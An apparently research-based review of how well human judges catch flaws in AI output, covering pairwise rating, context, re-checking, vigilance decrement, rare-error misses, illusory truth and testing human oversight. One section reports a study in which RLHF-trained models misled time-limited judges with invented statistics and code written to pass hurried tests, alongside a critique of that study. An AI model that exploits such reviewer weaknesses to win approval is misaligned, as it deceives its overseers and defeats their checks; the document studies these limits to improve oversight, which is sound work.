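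Three English teachers rated human stories higher for relevance than GPT-2 stories (3.82 against 2.54) without seeing them side by side. The teachers had experience of marking student work, and they rated 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, so they already had a standard to judge GPT-2's stories by. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, whereas most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. The fixed order is a weakness because the teachers may have been more tired of the task when they rated GPT-2's stories, but tiredness wouldn't explain why their grammar ratings stayed the same.

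Comparing stories can't help raters who don't read them. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. The teachers spent longer on the GPT-2 stories partly because they didn't know a machine had written them and tried to work out what the author meant.

### Judging a sentence or the whole document

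How much text judges see at once can determine which flaws they can find. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that a system for translating Chinese news into English had reached the level of professional translators, but their raters had scored one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used the same translations and asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article of about eight sentences.

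The translators who could see the Chinese original judged which version conveyed its meaning better. They chose the machine translation for 50% of single sentences but only 37% of whole articles. With ties excluded, they preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 judgments of sentences and 104 of 178 judgments of articles. Other translators saw only the English and judged which version read better. They chose the machine translation for 32% of sentences and 22% of articles.

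One article was about an app whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A reader of the whole article can see that the names don't match, but someone who sees only one of these sentences might accept the name, especially without the Chinese. The system translated each sentence separately and couldn't keep names consistent, so the flaw was systematic, and the usual evaluation was almost certain to miss it.

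The experiment was small, with only four translators for each of the two questions, and several of them judged the same articles. Treating those judgments as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. On that assumption, the change in judgments on the first question when translators read articles instead of sentences is about 2.5 times its standard error. Both groups' judgments also moved in the same direction. Reading an article takes longer than reading a sentence, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra time from that of extra context. But spending more time on one sentence wouldn't show a translator how the app's name was translated in the next.

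### Flaws that both outputs share

In both experiments, a person wrote one of the two texts. In RLHF, raters usually compare two outputs from the same model, which are likely to have the same faults.

Suppose a flaw appears in a share q of a model's outputs, independently each time. A comparison between two outputs says something about the flaw only if exactly one of them has it, which happens with probability

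2q(1 − q).

The share of comparisons in which only one output has the flaw is highest, at 50%, when half of all outputs have it. The share falls to 18% when 10% of outputs have the flaw, and also when 90% do, because in that case both outputs in most pairs have it. By contrast, a judge who rates single outputs sees a flaw more often the more common it is.

Comparing two models helps only if they have different flaws. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't, and Kelly and colleagues found something similar for plain errors. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same version. They gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 attempts, while all 18 gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three versions combined. Anyone who compared two models on the version that most models failed would usually have seen two wrong answers, and might have been reassured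 if they agreed.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether judges notice a planted flaw less often when it appears in both outputs they are comparing than when they see one output alone. They might notice it just as often if they are allowed to report flaws in both outputs.

### Going over the same output twice

A judge who catches 72% of an output's flaws on each look will catch 92% after two looks if the looks are independent, but still only 72% if the judge misses the same flaws both times.

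Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied second checks of machine translations in *MQM Re-Annotation*. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error in a translation and label its type and severity. Translators in this experiment received a translation with errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The existing marks were the translator's own, another translator's or an automatic system's, and the translators were not told which.

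| Source of the first marks | Deleted, Chinese–English | Added, Chinese–English | Deleted, English–German | Added, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 11% | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Another translator | 25% | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| An automatic system | 29% | 174% | 25% | 202% |

(All figures are percentages of the number of errors already marked.)

Translators who rechecked their own error marks mostly added more. They had found about 75% of the final list on the first pass for Chinese–English and 69% for English–German, not counting marks they later deleted. If the additions were real errors, experienced professionals had missed at least a quarter of the errors the first time. The very large additions to the automatic marks are easier to explain, because those systems had marked far fewer errors to begin with.

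There's no answer key for translation errors, so Riley and colleagues checked whether a second pass made separate groups of translators agree more, and it did. For English–German, two translators' first passes agreed 57% of the time on which of two translations was better or whether they were equal. When both sides had gone through a second pass, agreement rose to 66%, and for Chinese–English it rose from 53% to 57%. The marked passages also overlapped more, but that is weaker evidence because people who mark more text will overlap more by chance.

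A different translator added more errors to the list than the original translator did, but also deleted twice as many, so some of the extra changes were probably differences of opinion. For English–German, the final lists were about the same length whichever translator made the changes.

Marks from an earlier pass can also mislead the next checker. In one document for each language pair, the researchers planted false errors by labelling random words as major errors, though none of three translators had objected to those words. Translators left 13% of these labels unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few people account for much of this, including one who kept 79% of the labels. The median translator kept 9% and 14%, respectively. A second judge who sees the first judge's verdicts is therefore not fully independent and can leave false alarms in place.

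Translators who rechecked their own work spent more time on it in total, and the experiment doesn't test whether a slower first pass would have found the same errors. Extra time can't explain the better results from correcting automatic marks, because this took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing. Those results agreed better, on nearly every measure, with the lists that other translators had gone over twice.

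Karpinska and colleagues also found that teachers in their study sometimes changed their ratings. Before discussing 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most, two of the teachers rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own previous rating because of a simple lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories.

Riley and colleagues also mention work by Song and colleagues (2025), who had translators mark errors in two translations side by side and got more consistent ratings. Consistent ratings are useful for ranking systems, but they don't prove that people found more of the errors, since two raters can agree about which translation is better while both miss a mistake that appears in each.

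### Hand-picked samples

The sampling formulas all assume that the judge sees a random selection of outputs. People often see outputs that someone else has selected, and Kamali and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They took 39 of the AI images they had picked for their website, generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt, and showed all 482 new images to visitors.

The hand-picked image was harder to detect than the average new image in 35 of the 39 cases, and harder than the hardest new image in 18. In one example, visitors were right about the hand-picked image only 37% of the time, while their accuracy on new images from the same prompt ranged from 42% to 83%.

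Across all the prompts, the hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Selection alone, without any special skill at writing prompts, would produce about the same result. The researchers had kept 450 of more than 3,000 images, or roughly one in seven. The hardest of seven images will be harder to detect than a new one from the same prompt seven times out of eight, or 88% of the time.

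The effect was largest for the most convincing pictures. Visitors were 31 percentage points more accurate on the new images when they had judged the hand-picked one correctly only 30% to 50% of the time. The difference fell to 4 points for hand-picked images they had judged correctly more than 80% of the time. People who judge an image generator by its most impressive pictures will therefore overestimate its usual output the most.

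Selection can also work in the other direction. Kelly and colleagues began designing their test by collecting widely shared posts about models failing at simple tasks. A person who knows a model mainly from such posts will overestimate how often it fails, and a person who knows it from a company's demonstrations will underestimate it. The second error can be very large. If a flaw appears in half of a model's outputs, and someone picks one output from every seven to show, choosing one without the flaw whenever possible, the flaw will appear in only 0.8% of what the audience sees, or about twice in 300 outputs.

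## Experiments on long sessions, rare flaws and repeated claims

Psychologists have found three ways in which repetition can make detection worse: people's attention slips during a long session, they miss more targets when targets are rare, and they find a claim more believable when they have come across it before. The first finding gives reason to doubt the skimming calculation's assumption that a judge is as alert on the 600th item as on the first. Most of this evidence comes from radar displays, baggage X-rays, medical images and trivia, so applying it to AI output is largely an inference.

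### Missing more as the session goes on

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

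Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank dial. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or 1% of the time. Some people watched for two hours without a break, while others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, but people who took the break recovered completely. Psychologists call the decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

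Telling people to be careful didn't prevent the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. In one version of the experiment, participants were told that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and to expect more signals, but they did no better. In another, they got a phone call after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute this improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement. Feedback on performance also reduced or eliminated the decrement.

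Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that watching uses up a limited mental resource, which would make people less able to tell a skip from a normal step. Another is that people get bored and stop looking for part of the time. A third is that they keep looking but need more evidence before they report anything. This might be because they've learned that signals are rare or because their motivation fades, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes.

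Suppose a judge starts a session with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and the hit rate later falls to 60%. The three theories predict different false alarm rates:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if only sensitivity has fallen | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Later, if only the criterion has become stricter | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 |
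| Later, if the judge isn't looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

In the last row, a judge who sometimes looks away reports fewer flaws, both real and imagined. Researchers who use the standard formulas will find a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though neither has changed while the judge is looking.

Early experiments disagreed about the cause of the decrement. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Skimming AI images at one per second and comparing each with a remembered idea of how hands look is arguably such a task. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity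 fell in most of them, including many slower and easier tasks.

Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these losses could be artefacts. People on watch rarely make false alarms, and as *Beyond detection rate* explains, a stricter criterion can't lower the false alarm rate much if it starts near zero. If hits fall from 80% to 60% and false alarms start at 1%, a pure change of criterion should reduce false alarms to about 0.2%. With 100 sound items in each part of the session, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 1 to about 0.2, a difference too small to detect.

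To get around this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words for four-legged creatures, and gave one group some tempting lures, which were words for creatures without four legs. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures and found that people's criterion became stricter over the session while their sensitivity held steady. Klein and Feltmate think it would go too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls. They also describe a reanalysis of a large dataset in which an apparent loss of sensitivity was better explained by lapses, when people didn't respond to the display at all.

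How much of this applies to AI output depends on whether the flaw stays in view. The pointer's skip was gone in a second, whereas a wrong figure in a report is still there when the reader's attention returns. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view. On that view, reading long AI reports should be safer than watching a coding agent's commands scroll past, although a tired reader can still turn a page without reading it. Short breaks take little time, so they are worth trying in both cases.

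### Missing more when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It's a problem in real screening, where targets can be even rarer. In North American breast screening, for example, three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

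That article also notes that, unlike in Mackworth's task, a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on. Most people review AI output this way too, so the prevalence effect is probably the more relevant of the two for written answers and pictures.

A later experiment, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gives enough detail to work out what changed:

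| | Half the displays have a target | One in ten has a target |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 58% | 40% |
| False alarms | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.93 | 1.45 |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 94% |

People missed more than half of the rare targets. They could still tell targets from other items as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to report one. Their overall accuracy went up because most displays had no target, so "no" was nearly always right.

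This isn't foolish. For someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, signal detection theory says that the criterion should move by

ln(9) / d′ ≈ 0.95

when prevalence drops from a half to a tenth, since the odds against a target go from 1 to 9. These people moved theirs by only 0.52, although they had started out stricter than they needed to be. The trouble is that missing a cancer or a dangerous instruction usually costs much more than a false alarm, and accuracy counts the two equally.

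Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The 1.8 is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Even so, the effect would be unimportant only if the estimate were far too high.

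People may also give up sooner. In a leading theory, from Wolfe and Van Wert, one threshold sets how much evidence a searcher needs before calling something a target, and a second sets how long they search before deciding there isn't one. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tested the second by adding targets to displays while people were already searching. When targets appeared early, people inspected fewer items before answering "absent" on other displays. The experiment varied how quickly people found targets rather than how many there were, but it suggests that a reviewer who is used to finding flaws in AI output quickly may stop before reaching a well-hidden one. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that earlier quitting explains why people miss rare targets.

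### Feedback can make rare flaws harder to catch

Feedback helped readers of Czech texts and viewers of StyleGAN faces, but at least half of the decisions in those experiments involved something AI-made. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare, feedback after every item makes the prevalence effect larger. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

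Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and broaden a category as it becomes rarer. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items one at a time began to include milder cases in the category. A reviewer of an improving model might likewise start to flag smaller and smaller faults. This happens mostly when the category has a vague boundary. In searches for a definite object, withholding feedback usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it.

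The remedies that work mostly change how common people think the targets are:

- Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback, between long stretches without feedback in which targets were rare. People stayed readier to report targets during the long stretches.
- Schwark and colleagues gave false feedback, telling people they had missed targets that weren't there. People then caught more of the real ones.
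- Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a mammogram task, and people became too ready to report cancer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best field test. On a commercial app, 290 people competed for prizes by deciding whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. A third of the pictures had known answers and came with feedback. The rest were the actual labeling task and came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts. The researchers varied how common blasts were among the pictures with known answers.

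When blasts made up 20% of the known pictures too, people missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and had a false alarm rate of 10% to 15%. When blasts made up half of the known pictures, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. As with the bursts, the higher share mostly moved the criterion. An organisation would want that shift if it has the capacity to check the extra alarms.

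Adding more judges is a less dependable fix, because rarity biases them all towards missing the target. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the cells were blasts, and individuals missed 51% of them. A majority vote of seven people did slightly worse than one person, because voting amplifies whatever most people do. In the field experiment, where most individuals caught most blasts, combining nine votes still missed 28% of them.

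Asking for probabilities worked much better. Some participants said how likely each cell was to be a blast, and the researchers corrected the answers with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the pictures with known answers. If α is 1 and β is ln(3), for example, the formula triples the odds, and a stated 30% becomes 56%. Correcting each person's answers separately left individuals missing about 60% of blasts. But when the researchers averaged nine corrected answers and then corrected the average as well, misses fell to about 9%, with only 3% false alarms. The judges had apparently noticed something about many of the blasts that they were unwilling to call.

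Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the sets of labels, and the models largely reproduced the labellers' misses. The labellers were judging blood cells rather than AI output, but if the same thing happens in RLHF, raters would under-report rare flaws in the training data even when they can see them.

### Reviewing a model that is usually right

Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates give a rough idea of how the prevalence effect could affect someone who reviews AI output. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an old model that makes a mistake in half of them, and misses 7% of the flawed ones. About 35 flawed outputs get through. A new model makes a mistake in only 1% of its outputs, and the reviewer misses 30% of those, so three in 1,000 get through. The new model is still much safer to use, but while its flaws are 50 times rarer, undetected flaws are only about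 12 times rarer.

People may also check less thoroughly once they trust a system, which is known as automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey describe it as people giving less attention to whatever the machine is handling, according to a summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had relied less on the system and watched the road, according to *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024).

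Checking less isn't always a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which checking one line of a company's accounts takes 3 minutes and an undetected error costs 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it pays only if the chance of an error is above

27 / 600 = 4.5%.

Given these costs, a reviewer who stops doing full checks when the error rate falls to 2% is behaving sensibly. The paper tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which checked more when it learned that errors were more common, and it makes no claim about people. But the same arithmetic applies to anyone, so complacency can be usefully defined as checking less than the error rate and the cost of errors justify. People can easily become complacent in this sense because they often know neither number.

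Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from letting AI mistakes through. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists filmed videos from AI-written scripts without fixing phrases that the AI had obviously made up. The researchers suspect that the journalists treated the AI as the expert even in their own field. Users of AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they check less when they're short of time.

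*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts detected errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Given one planted error and one correct rating, they agreed less with the error 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 under the standard model.

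The experts changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21%) as after seeing a correct AI rating (17%). They may still have caught the errors, since someone who disagrees with a wrong AI rating has no reason to change their own. The experiment tested how well experts catch AI errors, but errors were fairly common and their frequency didn't vary, so it can't show whether experts would catch fewer if errors were rarer.

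### Planting known errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes that organisations test whether reviewers are still paying attention by discreetly adding mistakes to the AI's assistance during ordinary work and checking whether users notice them. Airports and hospitals have considered similar schemes for their screeners.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes the simpler method of tracking how often people disagree with an agent over time. A falling rate could mean that people have stopped thinking or that the agent has improved. Planted errors would help distinguish the two. If people still catch them, it's more likely that the agent has improved.

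Planting flawed outputs might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but it takes many of them. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed, an organisation would have to add 100 flawed ones to raise prevalence to 10%, or 980 to raise it to 50%, which would nearly double the reading. Epping and colleagues' approach takes less extra work where judges already review known items for quality control, because the organisation only has to change the mix of those items.

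The evidence that planting known targets improves detection is mixed. Bursts of frequent targets and balanced feedback both reduced misses, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets in a breast-screening task was no better than having two people screen the images. A second reader is expensive, so planting could still be worthwhile if it worked nearly as well and cost less. None of these three tests used AI output.

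Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. If planting raises the prevalence of errors from 1% to 10%, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of all errors, planted or not, so their score won't reflect how they perform in ordinary weeks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors test only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every sign error in a piece of AI research could still miss a flaw in its reasoning that nobody had anticipated.

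### Believing a claim because it is familiar

The experiments so far are about failing to report a flaw, but repetition can also make a false statement seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they're unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of those statements with new ones, and they tend to rate the repeated ones as truer.

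Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. On average, people rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.52 and new ones at 4.14, and repeated statements seemed truer at all four intervals. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising with more repetition.

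The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable when most of what people hear repeatedly is true. Prior knowledge offers limited protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that repetition increased belief even among people who accept the science that the claims deny.

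Repetition has a modest effect on how true a statement seems. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects. The effect was about the same for true and false statements. In signal detection terms, repetition therefore seems to shift people's criterion for calling a statement true more than it reduces their sensitivity to the difference between true and false statements.

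If familiarity made every claim seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, a fact-checker who rejects 76% of false claims and 26% of true ones on first reading would then reject only 63% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones. They would be no worse at telling true from false, but they would accept 37% of false claims instead of 24%.

What people do when they first see a statement matters a great deal:

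| First encounter | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Just reading or listening | 0.47 |
| Doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether it is true | 0.10 |

Someone who checks each claim as it comes up is therefore much less affected by repetition than someone who skims an answer and comes back to it later, although Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to fade after about two days. Repetition also had a larger effect on statements that people first saw for more than five seconds than on those they saw more briefly. That result depends on how the researchers filled in missing data. If it holds, it is an exception to the benefits of looking longer, and the reason may be that extra time with an unchecked claim only makes it more familiar.

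General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when people first encountered a particular statement with some indication that it was false, they later rated it as slightly less true than a new one. Feedback and information about unreliable sources seemed to work better than simple labels, though this comparison rests on only a few results of each type.

The meta-analysis covers trivia, headlines and various other claims, but not conversations with chatbots. There are good reasons to expect the effect there too. It appears for rumours, advertising and news, and it doesn't seem to depend on where a statement comes from. It also persists when a claim is reworded, which matters because a chatbot rarely makes the same mistake in exactly the same words. Different models tend to give similar answers and often get the same questions wrong, so a user who asks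 a second chatbot for confirmation may see the false claim again.

### Testing whether human oversight works

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't ensure a better outcome. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and that signal detection theory is a good way to find out whether they do.

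An overseer with low sensitivity may need training, better information or a different job, but more training could be a waste of time for one whose criterion is too strict. Langer, Baum and Schlicker suggest looking at features of the task, the system and the person that could affect sensitivity or the criterion.

They apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, which are harder to score. Whether a diagnosis is wrong doesn't depend on who judges it, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision unfair. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms, and an overseer who holds a different standard will appear to have low sensitivity even if they apply their own standard accurately.

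*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. The Act says overseers should remain aware of their tendency to trust AI too much, and a checklist could ask whether an organisation has told them about it. Such a warning is easy to verify but probably achieves little. Mackworth's danger warning didn't help his observers, and general warnings didn't noticeably weaken the illusory truth effect.

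The alternative is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period and count the errors they catch. The older research suggests that such a test should last as long as a real shift, because a ten-minute test would end before most of the vigilance decrement has set in. Errors should also be as rare as they are in practice, but this makes the test very time-consuming. If 1% of outputs are flawed, an overseer has to review about 5,000 of them to see 50 flaws, which takes 83 hours at a minute each. Even then, a measured hit rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If half the outputs were flawed, 100 would be enough to include 50 flaws, but if overseers behave like baggage screeners, the test would greatly overstate how well they catch errors in their actual job.

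## Experiments on judging correctness under a time limit

Experiments on error detection give people minutes instead of seconds, because they have to read an answer or run a program before judging it. They still often have too little time to check everything, or can't see the facts they need to decide whether the output is correct.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem,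 and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, one passage takes 15 minutes to read. Within the time limit, the judges could read about a fifth of it, and less if they also read the model's argument.

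| Task | Wrong outputs caught, before → after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

(Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that people accepted and call it the false positive rate. The first column of results shows the remainder, which is the hit rate, since the flaw is the wrong answer.)

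Guessing would make the judges wrong 50% of the time, so those in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The model's accuracy had barely improved in any of the three settings.

People also approved more outputs after the training, which might suggest that they had only become more lenient. The published figures allow a check. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct and f the share of correct outputs that people reject (the false alarm rate). A wrong output that someone accepts counts as both an approval and an error, so these cases cancel out in the difference:

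approval rate − error rate = c(1 − f) − cf = c(1 − 2f).

If c stays the same, the false alarm rate f can change only when approvals and errors change by different amounts. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, so f barely changed. For the reading models, with about half of the answers correct, f fell by about 2 points for the model trained on general preferences and rose by about 10 for the other. Leniency alone would have lowered f substantially in all three cases, so the judges had mostly become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

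The judges kept trying, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and slightly more time on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. The model had learned to pass the kind of simple tests that people write in a hurry, because the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

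Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues' *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) as evidence that assertive wording can also lead people to approve flawed answers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the training half of the experiment. They found that the training code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that scored the answers during training was not given the story. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers, but not correct ones.

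When they used a newer model, gave it the whole story and made a few smaller changes, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the scores no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three settings. They found similar but milder issues in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

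Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on approval can reward it for misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so its figures still describe how people handled those outputs. People had three minutes, left most of the passage unread, and accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. But the experiment is now poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

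### Checking a model that is usually right

Wen and colleagues' judges might have done better with more time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that gave people more time. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, and people knew that it was usually but not always right.

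Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. Anyone who simply accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

Each person had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right, a hit rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. This slightly overstates their ability to spot errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

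A quite different experiment produced almost the same rates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In the consultancy condition, a single AI adviser was randomly assigned to argue that a claim was true or that it was false, and the judge could ask it questions. Sessions took about 11 minutes. The published breakdown implies that people rejected 37% of the wrong advice and 16% of the right advice, for a d′ of about 0.7. Among judges whose adviser was wrong, 61% had the right answer before the conversation and 37% had it afterwards.

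Whether checking is worth doing at all depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the adviser is right with probability r, and the judge has a hit rate h and a false alarm rate f. The judge beats blind acceptance only by correcting more wrong answers than the right ones they throw away:

(1 − r) × h > r × f.

With the rates from Recchia and colleagues' experiment, this holds only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time. It was right 75% of the time, so people lost four points by using their own judgment. With a model that is right 95% of the time, a judge who catches 37% of its errors has to keep false alarms below 2% just to break even. (The prevalence effect would probably lower both rates as errors became rarer.)

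In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to rule out the obvious explanations for poor performance. They hired 106 freelancers who had already done well on a small version of the task and paid them \$17.50 per question. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

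People with the list of suggested points were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the points would help a non-expert, so the list may mostly have taken up time.

Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This remained true in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a \$15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who had read the answer seem to have gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of it.

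An extra group of ten people supports this reading. They did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. If their mistakes and GPT-4's had been independent, combining the two sources well should have given about 82%. The people who had both sources got 74%, so seeing the answer first seems to have cancelled most of what their research could have added. Ten people are too few to be sure of the 73%, and both the group and GPT-4 probably got the hardest questions wrong, which would lower the 82%. But two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

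Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier and more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The gains may have come from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the chatbot. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the chatbot doesn't.

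### Hearing both sides

A judge who hears only one adviser has to find the flaws in the argument without help. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find an error unaided can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

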